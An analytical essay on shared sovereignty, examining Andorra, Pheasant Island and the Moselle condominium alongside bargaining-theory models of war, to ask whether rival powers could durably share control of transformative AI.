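# Does joint rule last only when the prize is small? Shared sovereignty and control of transformative AI

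## What joint rule is and what counts as a low stake

Joint rule means that two or more powers hold authority over the same thing together, without dividing it. States seldom try it, and most of those that did gave it up. The best-known survivors are Andorra, a group of valleys in the Pyrenees; Pheasant Island, an islet in the river between France and Spain; and the stretch of the Moselle that separates Germany from Luxembourg. Neighbouring powers have shared each of them for two centuries or more, and none was worth much to its holders. One simple account is that joint rule between rivals lasts when the prize matters little compared with their power. Whether that explains these cases depends on what "small" means and which arrangements count as joint rule.

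### Kinds of joint rule

The main form of joint rule in international law is the condominium. *Condominium Arrangements in International Practice* (Samuels, 2008) defines it as joint sovereignty of two or more states over a territory, which may be land or water. Lawyers took the idea from Roman rules on undivided joint property, so no holder owns a particular part. Together the holders may exclude outsiders. Rossi's *Jura novit curia?* describes the veto each one has, which lets it stop another from doing anything that harms its interests. Somebody must still run the courts, collect taxes and decide who is a citizen. The holders can appoint a common governor for this, or agree on a tribunal to settle their disputes.

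A condominium usually begins with a treaty, but states can also inherit one. In its ruling on the Gulf of Fonseca in Central America, the International Court of Justice (1992) noted that lawyers normally use the word for a "structured system" of joint government, and that states could hardly set one up without an agreement. But the court also accepted that several new states can inherit joint title from their predecessor if nobody had drawn a boundary through the area. States may therefore share title to a place without having built a common government for it.

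In a co-principality, two princes share the headship of a state. Andorra is the present-day example, and its princes are the president of France and the Bishop of Urgell in Spain. Unlike a condominium, Andorra is a state in its own right, and its joint rulers are individuals rather than states. Lawyers disagree on how much this matters. Perkins (2014), in *Edification from the Andorran Model*, treats Andorra as a condominium and finds hope in it for other disputes. Samuels calls it a condominium in one footnote but says a few notes later that it is not strictly one, because a bishop is not a state. The classification matters here because excluding Andorra would remove one of the longest records of joint rule.

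Rotation is joint rule in which the holders take turns. France and Spain do this with Pheasant Island, where each is in charge for about half the year. An arrangement can also combine rotation with simultaneous rule. Under the 1278 agreement that founded Andorra's shared lordship, the bishop's and the count's officers judged cases together, while the two lords collected one of the taxes in alternate years, according to Alto's *Historian* (2025), an article on an Andorran news site.

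Partition is the obvious alternative to joint rule. Each side rules its own piece alone, which removes the need to cooperate but requires a line that both can accept, and sometimes no such line exists. An article from the Middle East Policy Council, a policy organisation in Washington, argues that no Israeli government could accept a redivision of Jerusalem and no Palestinian leadership could accept having no share of it, so only joint sovereignty over the undivided city remains. Under a lease, one state keeps the title and lets another use or administer the land, usually for a payment and a fixed term. *Ten Ways of Settling an Insoluble Territorial Dispute* lists leased territory as a separate model from condominium.

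A trustee governs for the benefit of the inhabitants and is supposed to prepare them for self-government, whereas the holders of a condominium hold it for themselves and need not plan to leave. Several states can act as trustees together without sharing sovereignty. Lawyers call it a coimperium when several states govern a territory that belongs to someone else. Samuels classes the Allied occupation of Germany after 1945 as a coimperium, arguing that Germany still existed in law after its surrender. According to Rossi, the jurist Hans Kelsen called the same occupation a condominium because he thought the old political order had ended. Joint rule in the broad sense includes such caretaker governments, but they are weaker evidence about whether rivals can share something that each would like to keep.

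### Whether joint rule can be permanent

Samuels quotes Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer of the twentieth century, who found nothing in legal theory or the nature of sovereignty that would make a permanent condominium impossible. Samuels accepts that every territory needs some authority with the last word, but argues that this need not be a single state if those sharing sovereignty have agreed on how to reach final decisions.

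The Gulf of Fonseca ruling supports Lauterpacht on the law. The operative text, as the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Land, Island and Maritime Frontier Dispute* (1992) summarises it, provides that El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua continue to hold the waters jointly, with no end date. For the central part of the line across the gulf's mouth, the joint entitlement stands "unless and until" someone draws a boundary. "Permanent" here therefore means that the arrangement does not expire, though its holders can still agree to end it.

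Lauterpacht suspected, however, that a condominium would work in practice only between states that already understand each other and cooperate, and that such states would find a simpler solution first. If that is right, almost no condominia should last, since the states that could run one do not need it. On the low-stakes account, though, even rivals who do not much trust each other may leave a joint arrangement alone, because neither would gain enough by overturning it.

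James Schneider, writing in an encyclopedia of international law, was much more dismissive of condominia. Schneider considered them relics of feudal times that in the twentieth century never became more than "an emergency or temporary solution or a measure of last resort". Schneider also thought each case too peculiar to yield general rules. If so, any claim about what lets joint rule last would be hopeless.

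Samuels, who wrote to revive the idea, makes two replies to Schneider. The first is that the territories the victors set up after the First World War were not condominia, so their troubles are not evidence against condominium. That is a fair point about definitions, but a definition strict enough to exclude those failures also excludes Andorra. The second is that condominia failed because states thought sovereignty was indivisible, and that states no longer think so. Samuels points to the European Union, whose members have handed powers to common institutions. More recently, Baldacchino (2026), in *‘Autonomy plus’ meets ‘Sovereignty plus’*, has described a world of "fractured sovereignty", in which many small territories have some self-rule under a larger state and some small states rely on a larger one for protection.

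Neither development is quite what Samuels needs. European Union members pool certain powers over their own territories rather than dividing control of one prize as rivals. Most of Baldacchino's territories are subordinate to a patron, in relations that Baldacchino describes as still colonial, so they show that sovereignty comes in degrees but not that equals can share it.

In Samuels's survey, condominia on the frontier between their holders have generally not lasted as long as colonial ones far from both. Samuels attributes this to distance and to everyday administration, because people and money cross a frontier all the time and questions of nationality and voting come up more often. Yet Andorra, Pheasant Island and the Moselle all lie on frontiers and have lasted, so something other than distance kept them going. Their small value is an obvious candidate.

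Samuels briefly considers the size of the prize and argues against the low-stakes account. Samuels concedes that a reader might dismiss the example of a boundary stream shared by Prussia and the Netherlands because of the "small stakes", but replies that the Gulf of Fonseca involves valuable rights to fish and minerals, and that the states there have also kept to the rules. This is thin support. Samuels was writing only sixteen years after the ruling on the gulf, and Honduras and Nicaragua had both opposed joint sovereignty in the case, so the example hardly shows that rivals will choose to share something valuable. Samuels nevertheless suggests condominium for Jerusalem, Kashmir and the Caspian Sea, where the stakes are much higher than on Pheasant Island. In a footnote, Samuels also regrets that people propose condominium only for the most extreme disputes, when smaller ones might benefit.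 If the low-stakes account is right, joint rule is more likely to last in those smaller disputes than in the three places Samuels names.

### Three meanings of a low stake

A ruler's stake is what that ruler would gain by holding the whole prize instead of a share. Calling the stake low can mean at least three things.

A prize may be small relative to the losses from fighting for it, even if it is large in itself. The relative stake is the value of the prize divided by what a ruler would lose, in money, soldiers and trade, by taking it by force. When this ratio is below 1, fighting is a bad bargain even for a ruler who is certain to win. Two empires could share a rich province for generations if a war over it would ruin them both, and anything that makes war more damaging to them protects the arrangement just as a fall in the province's value would. A low relative stake leaves a wide range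 of divisions that every party prefers to fighting, which theorists of war call the bargaining range.

The prize may also be small compared with everything else the rulers own, a comparison that leaves out war. A ruler with forty provinces may hardly care whether they own all or half of a forty-first, and their ministers will have more pressing concerns. But the same indifference makes them less willing to defend the province, which can matter a good deal.

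A stake can also be low because the prize can't change the balance of power between the rulers, which has little to do with the income it brings. A fortress above a strait can cost more to garrison than it earns and still decide the next war, so a ruler who shares it has to worry about how the partner will use it. The lords of Andorra seem to have had this worry in 1278. Each could call up Andorran men to fight, but Alto reports that under their agreement neither could use them against the other.

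An invented example shows how these can differ. Two kingdoms, Arle and Borne, each have possessions worth 1,000 crowns, and they also share a valley worth 20, half each. Taking the whole valley would gain either kingdom 10 crowns, or one per cent of the value of its other possessions.

Suppose first that a few customs officers are the valley's only guard. Arle could occupy it in a night at a cost of 2. Borne would need a war costing 200 to win back a half-share worth 10, so it would let the matter drop. The valley's low value therefore leaves it exposed. Although the valley is trivial beside what the kingdoms own, the relative stake for Arle is 10, because seizing it costs so little.

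Now suppose that both peoples come to revere a shrine in the valley, so that each crown would value the whole valley at 600. Both keep strong garrisons there, and taking it would mean a war costing each side 900. The valley is now worth more than half as much as everything else either kingdom has, but the relative stake is only two thirds, and the shrine adds nothing to either army. Neither crown can profit from a fight, even though both care intensely about the valley.

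In the final case, the shrine is gone but the garrisons remain, so the valley is again worth 20 and a war for it would cost 200. A road now runs through the valley to Borne's capital. Judged by its income, the valley is a small prize on either comparison. But if Arle alone held the valley, Arle could put an army outside the capital within a day and demand land worth 100 crowns, then demand more the following year.

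These later demands can be counted as part of what the valley is worth, and its relative stake is then not low. Power still deserves separate treatment. A deal over the shrine leaves both kingdoms as strong as before, so they can bargain again on the same terms. But if a deal gives Arle more control of the road, Arle is stronger in every later negotiation, and Borne has no good reason to believe a promise that Arle will never use the advantage.

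The phrase "matters little beside their power" does not distinguish these three senses of a low stake. Andorra, Pheasant Island and the Moselle, the famous survivors of joint rule, look like low stakes in all three senses, so we cannot tell from them which sense explains why joint rule lasted. Testing that requires prizes that were low stakes in some senses but not others, such as a valuable territory that two powers shared, or one of little value that became valuable after they had signed the agreement.

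Which sense of "low stake" matters is a pressing question when the prize may not stay small. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the distribution of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and one proposal is for rival states or companies to control it jointly. People also ask whether to share control of the long-term future, meaning decisions about the resources that humanity and its successors can reach over the coming centuries and beyond. In both cases, the value may grow so fast that a share that looked modest at the signing could outweigh everything else the parties own some years later. If joint rule lasts only where the prize is a minor part of its holders' wealth, such growth would end it. If joint rule depends on the prize's value relative to the cost of fighting, it could survive as long as that cost kept pace. If the danger lies in the power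 the prize confers, limits on what each holder may do with the AI and against whom, like the rule about Andorran soldiers, could matter more than how much the AI is worth.

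## Andorra, Pheasant Island and the Moselle: how they work and what they are worth

Writers on condominium tend to mention Andorra, Pheasant Island and the Moselle together, but the three differ greatly in what their rulers share and how they share it. Andorra is a country of about 90,000 people with a parliament and a banking industry. Pheasant Island is an uninhabited strip of land, and the Moselle condominium is mostly water. None of the three has had an entirely smooth history.

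### Andorra

By 1278 the bishops of Urgell and the family of the counts of Foix had been in conflict for nearly a century. Six mediators shaped the settlement, an arbitral award that bound both lords' successors, according to Alto's report of a lecture by the historian Albert Villaró. Only three of its twelve clauses concerned Andorra.

*Cosenyoriu asimètric* (Gascón 2019) shows that the bishop's and the count's shares were unequal from the start. Their bailiffs in the valleys normally judged together, but either could act alone if the other was away, so neither lord could stop the courts by withholding his bailiff. In the years when the annual tribute went to the bishop, he could collect no more than 4,000 sous, while the count had no limit in his years. The count also got more of the courts' revenue. In return, he had to swear homage to the bishop, which formally made him the bishop's vassal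 for Andorra.

A second agreement, in 1288, barred both lords from building fortresses in Andorra and required them to appoint its notaries jointly. The 1278 agreement had already barred each lord from using Andorran soldiers against the other, so the valleys were now of little military use to either lord.

The bishop's share has stayed with the diocese ever since, and Spain never acquired it. The counts of Foix, who held the other share, inherited Béarn in 1290, became kings of Navarre in 1479 and, with Henry IV in 1589, kings of France. Henry attached their share to the French crown, and it eventually passed to the presidents of the republic.

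Andorra's joint rule has been slightly less continuous than its reputation suggests. In 1396 Count Mateu of Foix claimed the crown of Aragon for his wife and invaded Catalonia by way of Andorra. The new king, Martin, drove him out and confiscated his share of the valleys, which Mateu's sister recovered in 1400. In 1512 Ferdinand the Catholic conquered Navarre, seized its royal family's lands within his own realms and granted Andorra to his wife, Germaine of Foix, for life. She never took possession, and the tribute still went to the queen of Navarre in 1513 and 1515. Gascón repeats an explanation from a church history of 1762–63, written 250 years after the event, that Germaine would have had to swear homage to the bishop, who was her own subject. Every territory she did take over is now part of Spain.

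Revolutionary France gave up its share in 1793, refusing the tribute as a feudal relic. Napoleon took the share back in 1806 at the Andorrans' request. In 1812 he annexed Catalonia, and his officials placed Andorra in the district of Puigcerdà, in a new French department called Sègre. Andorra was therefore annexed too, but only as a minor part of a much larger seizure. A royal decree reversed this after Napoleon's defeat. Together, these interruptions to joint rule lasted about twenty years in more than seven centuries.

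Andorra continued to pay its princes tribute until 1993. The French prince received about $460 in odd-numbered years, and the bishop received about $12, six hams, six cheeses and six live chickens in even-numbered years. In 1993 Andorrans voted for a written constitution, which both princes signed. Sovereignty now belongs to the Andorran people. The princes are jointly head of state, but most of their official acts need the signature of the head of government or the speaker of parliament, and they cannot veto ordinary laws. Acting on their own judgement, they can grant pardons together, and each appoints one member of the constitutional court and one of the council that oversees the judges. They can also ask the court to review a law before it takes effect, and certain treaties need their consent. If one prince is incapacitated, the other carries on alone, much as the bailiffs could in 1278.

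Both princes have also put pressure on Andorra by threatening to give up their titles. Nicolas Sarkozy did so in 2009, demanding that Andorra change its banking laws. The European Union was pressing for change too, and the country later introduced an income tax and ended bank secrecy. In 2014 the bishop, Joan Enric Vives, said he would abdicate if parliament legalised abortion, which is still illegal there. Such threats are believable because a French president loses very little by giving up the title, and a bishop may prefer abdicating to signing a law that the Church condemns.

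It is debatable whether this is still joint rule. Alto reports Villaró's view that the 1278 award remained in operation until the constitution replaced it almost 715 years later. Since then, the princes have shared an office with few powers.

### Pheasant Island

Pheasant Island lies in the Bidasoa river, between Hendaye in France and Irun in Spain. The two kingdoms signed the Treaty of the Pyrenees there in 1659, ending 24 years of war. A later treaty gave joint ownership its legal form in 1856, and a convention introduced rotation only in 1901, though people often date the present arrangement from 1659. Bockman's BBC report, *The island that switches countries every six months*, is therefore wrong to say the handovers have gone on for more than 350 years.

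The 1856 agreement, the Treaty of Bayonne, fixed the western part of the frontier. Its Spanish text is in the United Nations' *Tratado de limites entre Espana y Francia desde la embocadura del Bidasoa* (1979). Under Article 27, the island belongs undivided to both countries. Their frontier authorities must cooperate against crime on it, and the governments pay equally for works to protect it from the river. The treaty contains nothing about taking turns. Article 9 refers to the island as "remaining" common to the two nations, so the negotiators seem to have already considered it shared.

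France and Spain still nearly divided the island. Nakatani (2022) traces the drafts of the agreement in *世界唯一の「交代式」コンドミニウムとしての会議島*, a legal history of the island. When the frontier commission first discussed the island in 1854, it worried that gravel digging would make the island sink into the river. France proposed undivided ownership in 1855 and then, in January 1856, a half for each country. The two sides settled on undivided ownership only after a Spanish counter-proposal.

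The gap in the treaty became obvious in May 1877, when Spanish officers detained five young people from Hendaye who had landed on the island without permission. France demanded their release and complained that the treaty did not settle whose courts had jurisdiction. It proposed that each country should try its own citizens. According to Nakatani, the Spanish council of state objected that if nobody knew who had committed a crime, nobody would know which country had to investigate it. Spain preferred to alternate jurisdiction, as the two countries already did for salmon fishing in the river. The talks lapsed and resumed only in 1899, when a Spanish draft combined the two ideas. Each country would try its own citizens, and the two would take six-month turns policing the island.

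France and Spain signed the resulting convention on 27 March 1901, according to the papers of the French Senate committee that examined it (Sénat, *Commission chargée de l'examen du projet de loi*, 1902). Spain now administers the island from February to July and France from August to January. *Basque Fact of the Week* (2022), a blog on Basque history, confirms that the final terms kept both halves of the Spanish draft. It also describes a case that remains awkward, in which a French visitor does something during Spain's turn that is a crime only in France.

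Spain and France therefore take turns being responsible if something goes wrong on Pheasant Island, and there is no income to collect. Neither seems eager to spend money on the island, although the river threatens the condominium more than either country does. The Olive Press, a newspaper for English-speaking residents of Spain, reported in 2018 that the island had lost nearly half its size over the centuries and that there was little political will to pay for defences, despite the promise of 1856.

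### The Moselle

The condominium between Germany and Luxembourg also includes two smaller rivers, the Sauer and the Our. In 1815 the Congress of Vienna gave Prussia the land east of the three rivers and left the land west of them in the new Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, whose grand duke was the king of the Netherlands. Prussia and the Netherlands signed a border treaty at Aachen on 26 June 1816. Rivers that formed the border were to belong to the two states jointly. The same treaty left a mining district called Neutral Moresnet under shared rule, which ended after the First World War.

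Germany has since replaced Prussia, and Luxembourg has become fully independent of the Dutch crown, but the two states kept the rule of 1816 and confirmed it in a border treaty of 19 December 1984. The shared area runs from bank to bank and includes about fifteen river islands and the full length of the bridges between the two countries. France and Spain instead divided their bridge over the Bidasoa at Behobia. Each maintained its own half, and posts marked the border in the middle.

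The holders of the Moselle condominium make separate agreements for separate uses of the water, and no governor or joint council runs the whole. Luxembourg and the two neighbouring German states, Rhineland-Palatinate and Saarland, regulate fishing under a 1975 treaty. Shipping comes under the 1956 convention in which France, Germany and Luxembourg agreed to turn the river into a waterway for large barges. France paid most of the cost because it wanted cheap transport for Lorraine's steelworks. The waterway opened in 1964, with two dams and locks on the shared stretch, at Grevenmacher and Stadtbredimus.

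The most valuable works are on the Our, a small river. Under a 1958 treaty between Luxembourg and Rhineland-Palatinate, a company whose main shareholders are the Luxembourg state and a German utility built a pumped-storage power station at Vianden. The station has a capacity of about 1,300 megawatts, and its lower reservoir lies in the shared river valley. To build it, the governments needed a contract about who could use the water and who would get the electricity, but they did not need to decide who owned the river.

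Germany has twice overridden joint rule of the rivers by occupying Luxembourg, first from 1914 to 1918 and again from 1940. In 1942 it effectively annexed the country, which left no second state to share control. Joint rule resumed when Luxembourg regained its independence.

### What the prizes are worth

The table compares the prizes with their holders. Figures for output are rounded estimates for 2026, in current dollars.

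| | Area (km²) | People | Annual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra | 468 | 90,000 | $4.9 billion |
| Pheasant Island | 0.007 | none | none |
| Moselle, Sauer and Our condominium | under 10 | none | no separate figure |
| France | 550,000 | 69 million | $3.5 trillion |
| Diocese of Urgell, including Andorra | 7,630 | 216,000 (in 2014) | no separate figure |
| Spain | 506,000 | 49 million | $2 trillion |
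| Germany | 358,000 | 83 million | $5 trillion |
| Luxembourg | 2,586 | 0.7 million | $100 billion |

The Moselle forms the border for about 36 kilometres and is more than 100 metres wide, so that river alone makes up about four square kilometres of the condominium. Reference lists sometimes give the condominium's area as 0.72 square kilometres, which is too small.

Absorbing Andorra would raise France's output by about 0.14 per cent. The French president would gain even less by pushing the bishop out, because the princes do not tax Andorra's economy. The president would get only the other half of a mostly ceremonial office. Pheasant Island would increase France's area by about one part in 80 million.

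The prizes matter more to the weaker holders, the bishop of Urgell and Luxembourg. Andorra has more than a third of the people in the bishop's diocese, and without it he would no longer be a head of state. For Luxembourg, the three rivers make up almost all of the German border, and the Moselle is its only route for large barges. But the bishop has no army and Luxembourg's could not take anything from Germany, so only France and Germany could seize the prize by force, and they have little to gain from it.

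The holders are also very unequal in strength. Germany's economy is about fifty times the size of Luxembourg's, and France is far more powerful than the Bishop of Urgell. Why they would accept equal shares depends on how much the stronger one would lose by fighting, which is a question for bargaining theory.

### Other reasons they might have lasted

According to Alto, Villaró argues that the lords of Andorra, one backed by the papacy and the other a rising count, were roughly balanced in power, and that if either had been much stronger, he would probably have absorbed the valleys. This may well explain the settlement of 1278, but it explains less about the period after 1589, when one of the lords was the king of France. By then, the balance that mattered was between France and Spain, with Andorra as a small buffer between them. Gascón takes a similar view and treats the French succession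 as a fundamental step in making Andorra a separate country between two large monarchies.

Napoleon annexed Andorra in 1812, as soon as he had taken Catalonia. With no Spanish power left on the other side, he had no reason to keep Andorra separate. It was worth no more than before, so its low value did not protect it when he could take it without difficulty.

Local self-government may also explain why joint rule lasted. On 11 February 1419 the bishop allowed the Andorrans to hold an annual assembly to elect representatives to a council. The count's officer took ten months to confirm this because, Gascón explains, the count was busy with the Hundred Years War. Lords with larger concerns left the Andorrans to run their own affairs, and the Andorrans learned to profit from having two lords. When Catalan tax collectors treated them as foreigners in 1369, they replied that they belonged to Catalonia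 but had privileges exempting them from its war taxes. They had good reason to keep both lords, as their appeal to Napoleon before 1806 shows. Samuels also credits self-government under distant rulers, citing the New Hebrides in the Pacific. But self-government can't explain why joint rule lasted on Pheasant Island or the Moselle, where nobody lives. Even in Andorra, the small stake may partly explain self-government, since a richer valley would probably have attracted closer attention.

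Lauterpacht thought that condominium could work only between states on good terms. France and Spain have not fought each other since 1823, so they have been at peace for the whole of Pheasant Island's formal existence as a condominium. Nakatani gives the contrasting case of Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri river where Chinese and Soviet troops fought in March 1969. At 0.74 square kilometres, it is about a hundred times the size of Pheasant Island but still a trivial piece of land for two nuclear powers to fight over. The governments were already bitter enemies, and backing down would have meant losing face in a much larger quarrel. So a small area does not guarantee a small stake. Joint rule of Andorra and the Moselle, however, survived wars between the neighbouring powers, which suggests that hostility suspends such arrangements more often than it ends them.

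A river is awkward to divide because its channel moves, and a line down the middle can cut through a lock or a power station. Samuels adds that states sharing water usually care only about access and natural resources, whereas on land they must also settle citizenship and voting. Both points help to explain the Moselle, but they explain Pheasant Island poorly, because the Treaty of Bayonne did divide the Bidasoa, along the middle of its main channel at low tide, and left every other island with the country that already had it.

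That treaty also contains good evidence for the low-stakes account. Villages on the two sides of the Pyrenees had long shared mountain pastures under agreements with no end date. According to the treaty text published by the United Nations, these agreements had done great harm to peace between the villagers. The negotiators cancelled all but two of them and limited new ones to five years. For the disputed pastures of the Aldudes, they gave Spain sovereignty over one part and gave the French valley of Baigorry a perpetual lease there for 8,000 francs a year. In the same treaty, they kept joint ownership of an island that nobody could make a living from. Pasture rights are not sovereignty, and the two surviving agreements show that herders could sometimes share, but the negotiators mostly preferred a clear owner and a rent where the land was worth something.

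A small stake has not been enough by itself to preserve joint rule, though. Organyà, a little town south of Andorra, had a similar shared lordship. Gascón notes that the Aragonese royal family did replace the heirs of Foix there, and the crown eventually absorbed the town. Villaró observes that most such lordships disappeared with the old monarchies. Some of these little-known lordships must have been worth even less than Andorra, so looking only at the survivors makes a small stake seem more protective than it was.

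### Do the treaties restrain anyone?

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raise a broader doubt about such records in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accept that states keep most of their treaties and seldom need punishment to do so, but they think this mainly reflects the kind of treaty that states choose to sign. They call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it, and shallow if it asks for little change. Shallow treaties are easy to keep, so a high rate of compliance may just mean that most treaties are shallow.

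In their model, deeper treaties create a stronger temptation to cheat. Suppose two countries would each charge a 20 per cent tariff without a treaty. A treaty that lowers the tariff to 19 per cent might make cheating worth 1 to either country, and retaliation that inflicts a loss of 5 would easily deter it. A treaty that abolishes tariffs might make cheating worth 50, and the same retaliation would not deter it. Deeper cooperation therefore needs stronger enforcement, and a good record under shallow treaties with little enforcement doesn't show how deep ones would fare.

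By this measure, all three arrangements are shallow today. France would treat Pheasant Island almost the same without the 1901 convention. Germany does not want to close the Moselle to Luxembourg's barges, and a French president who was Andorra's only head of state would have little use for the position. The holders' compliance is therefore weak evidence that joint rule could restrain powers with a strong motive to break it.

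Scholars who give institutions more credit have two replies. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that most breaches come from unclear rules or a lack of means, and that states can usually deal with them by clarifying the rules and helping each other comply. Pheasant Island fits this argument well, since the quarrel of 1877 arose from a gap in the treaty and the two governments ended it by writing a better rule. But a gap is easy to fill when neither side wants anything the other would hate to give up.

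The second reply is that good design can make a demanding treaty work. In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), Ronald Mitchell compared two sets of rules against oil pollution from tankers. Limits on how much oil a ship could discharge at sea did little, because breaches were hard to detect. Rules requiring separate ballast tanks were expensive for shipowners, yet compliance was very high, because inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks and could refuse it papers or keep it in port. This is evidence that institutions can sustain a costly agreement. It also supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom on enforcement, because a ship stuck in port loses money.

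Of the three survivors, only Andorra seems to have begun with a deep agreement. By 1278 its two lords had been fighting over the valleys for generations, and the settlement made both give up things they had fought for. Its design somewhat resembles the tanker rules, since a new fortress in a mountain valley is hard to hide. The agreement held while both lords still wanted what they were sharing, but this hardest part of the test lasted little more than a decade, because the counts of Foix inherited Béarn in 1290 and began to turn their attention away from Andorra.

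## How the cost of fighting limits what can be shared

A strong power such as France will tolerate a weak partner's share as long as taking it would cost more than it is worth. The size of the share the weaker partner can keep therefore depends on the cost of fighting relative to the value of the prize.

### The bargaining range

The standard model comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War costs both sides something, so both would have done better to agree on the final settlement before fighting. An explanation of war between rational states must therefore show what kept them from a deal that both preferred, not just that each hoped to gain.

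In the model, states A and B dispute something that they can divide in any proportion and that each values at 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B does with probability 1 − p. Fighting has a cost of c_A for A and c_B for B, whoever wins. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A on average, and A will accept any share at least that large. War is worth 1 − p − c_B to B, so B will let A have any share up to p + c_B. Both sides prefer any division between those two limits, called the bargaining range, to fighting. The range always exists if war is costly and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

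Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking the whole sum and each pays $20. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

The model sets the value of the whole prize to 1, so the prize's size does not appear separately. The cost c_A is the damage from war as a fraction of what winning would bring, so it is the inverse of the relative stake. Fearon notes only in a parenthesis that if two states see little to gain from beating each other, their costs in the model are large even when neither expects much damage.

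The effect of size is easier to see with the units put back. Let V be the value of the prize in money, and let C_A and C_B be the costs of war in money. A's share, s, is then safe from attack by either side if

p − C_A/V ≤ s ≤ p + C_B/V

The width of this range is (C_A + C_B)/V. In the $100 example it runs from 30 to 70 per cent. If the prize is $1,000 and fighting still costs each person $20, it runs only from 48 to 52 per cent. The range keeps narrowing as the prize grows, but it never closes. In dollars, it is $40 wide in both cases.

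### When equal shares are safe

Fearon did not apply the model to joint rule, but the condition for an equal split takes only a line of algebra. Suppose A is the stronger side, so that p is above one half. B will not fight over an equal split, because half is already more than it could expect from a war. A will accept half only if p − C_A/V is no more than ½, which means

V ≤ C_A/(p − ½)

Suppose, for illustration, that A has a 90% chance of winning a war and that fighting would cost it 10. A will then accept an equal share only if the prize is worth at most 10/(0.9 − 0.5) = 25. If the prize is worth 100, A can expect 90 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it will accept no less than 80% of the prize.

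The condition also sets an upper limit on the relative stake, V/C_A. If A is certain to win, an equal split is safe as long as the prize is worth no more than twice what A would lose by fighting for it. The limit is 2 because A already has half the prize and would be fighting only for the other half. If A's chance of winning is 0.6, the limit rises to 10.

In the table, war costs each side 10. The middle column gives the shares for A that neither side would fight to change when p is 0.9. The last column gives the values of p at which neither side would fight to change an equal split.

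| Value of the prize | Safe shares for A if p = 0.9 | Values of p at which half each is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | any | any |
| 25 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

The last column may help explain why the famous cases of joint rule have lasted so long. Over several centuries, the balance of power between neighbours shifts a good deal. When the prize is worth 25, that balance can swing from nine to one in A's favour to nine to one in B's without giving either a reason to fight over equal shares. When the prize is worth 1,000, a shift of two percentage points from an even balance is enough to give one of them a reason to fight.

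Andorra went through such a swing when one of its two lords became king of France. Slantchev (2014) observes in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, that even a side certain to lose keeps some bargaining power, because it can make victory costly. The bishop could hardly do that himself. The cost to France of taking the valleys would have come mostly from trouble with Spain, and a few poor valleys were probably not worth it. Once Napoleon held Catalonia, that cost almost vanished, and even a tiny prize exceeds the limit when C_A is close to zero. Nobody has measured these costs, so the fit with the model is loose, but the same ratio can account for both the long survival of joint rule and Napoleon's annexation.

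### Matching shares to power

If the two sides are equally strong, p − ½ is zero and the limit on V disappears. They can share a prize of any size, because a war would give each half on average, minus the cost of fighting. Unequal powers can do the same if their shares match their chances of winning.

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, reaches a similar result in a model with more realistic bargaining. Two states take turns proposing a new division of territory, and the other can accept, make a counter-offer or attack. Both know p, but neither knows the other's cost of fighting. The risk of war is zero when the existing shares match the balance of power, and it generally rises as the gap between them grows. In the worked example, each side's cost is equally likely to be anything between nothing and the full value of the territory. If A's share differs from its chance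 of winning by g, the probability of war is g − g² when g is at most ½, and ¼ when g is larger. For an equal split, this gives a 9 per cent risk of war when p is 0.6 and 24 per cent when p is 0.9.

Powell was addressing an old dispute about whether peace is safer when power is evenly balanced or when one state is much stronger. Statistical studies had supported both views. On Powell's account, this may be because they left out how the states had already divided the benefits. An even balance of power is safest only when the benefits are also evenly divided.

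The size of the prize matters in this model for the same reason as before, because the costs of war are again fractions of the prize's value. Powell shows in a footnote that the risk of war is zero when the gap between shares and power is smaller than the lowest cost either side might have. The size of the prize relative to the cost of war therefore determines how big a gap the two sides can tolerate without risking war.

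An intolerable gap need not lead to war, either. Powell finds that if both sides know each other's costs, the satisfied state always gives up just enough to keep the dissatisfied one from attacking. In the example with a prize of 100, B would let A's share rise from 0.5 to 0.8, because B would then keep 20, while a war would bring it 10 − 10 = 0 on average. Raising the stake would therefore end equal rule, but joint rule could continue on unequal terms.

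Partners can easily agree to share revenue unequally, as with the cap on the bishop's tribute from Andorra. A veto is harder to adjust, because a partner either has one or doesn't. If the prize becomes valuable, the stronger partner will probably resent the weaker one's veto most.

### Disagreement about who would win

So far both sides have agreed on p. In the $100 example, Fearon supposes instead that each person is sure of winning and so expects $100 − $20 = $80 from a fight. No division can give both of them that much. Slantchev shows that, in general, no deal can satisfy both sides if their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by more than their combined costs of war, measured as a fraction of the prize.

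Small disagreements about who would win therefore matter more when the prize is large. Suppose two rivals are equally strong, but each puts its own chance of winning at 55 per cent. Their estimates of each side's chance then differ by 10 percentage points. If a war would cost each of them $20, they can share a $100 prize, because the combined cost is 40 per cent of the prize, which outweighs the disagreement. If the prize is worth more than $400, the combined cost is less than 10 per cent of it, and each would rather fight than accept half. The rivals can share a prize of any size equally only if they agree that they are equally strong.

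Rivals often have good reason not to settle the matter by showing each other their forces. Slantchev discusses China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, when it secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. If China had revealed them, the United States would probably have stayed out of the North, but it might have bombed them from the air instead. The Americans saw no preparations, took this for weakness and advanced.

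Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, ask whether any contract could overcome this problem. In their model each side knows only its own strength, and a mediator may propose any division, including one that depends on what the sides report about their strength. If fighting destroys very little, no contract can guarantee peace, because both sides may privately know that they are strong, and the prize is then too small to give each what it expects from a fight. But if fighting would destroy more than half the prize, everyone will accept an equal split, since even a certain winner would end up with less than half. An equal split is therefore again enough to satisfy a certain winner only if the prize is worth at most twice the cost of war. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, likewise finds that a government unsure of an opposing group's strength chooses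 a division that ensures peace when the uncertainty is low, and accepts some risk of war when it is high.

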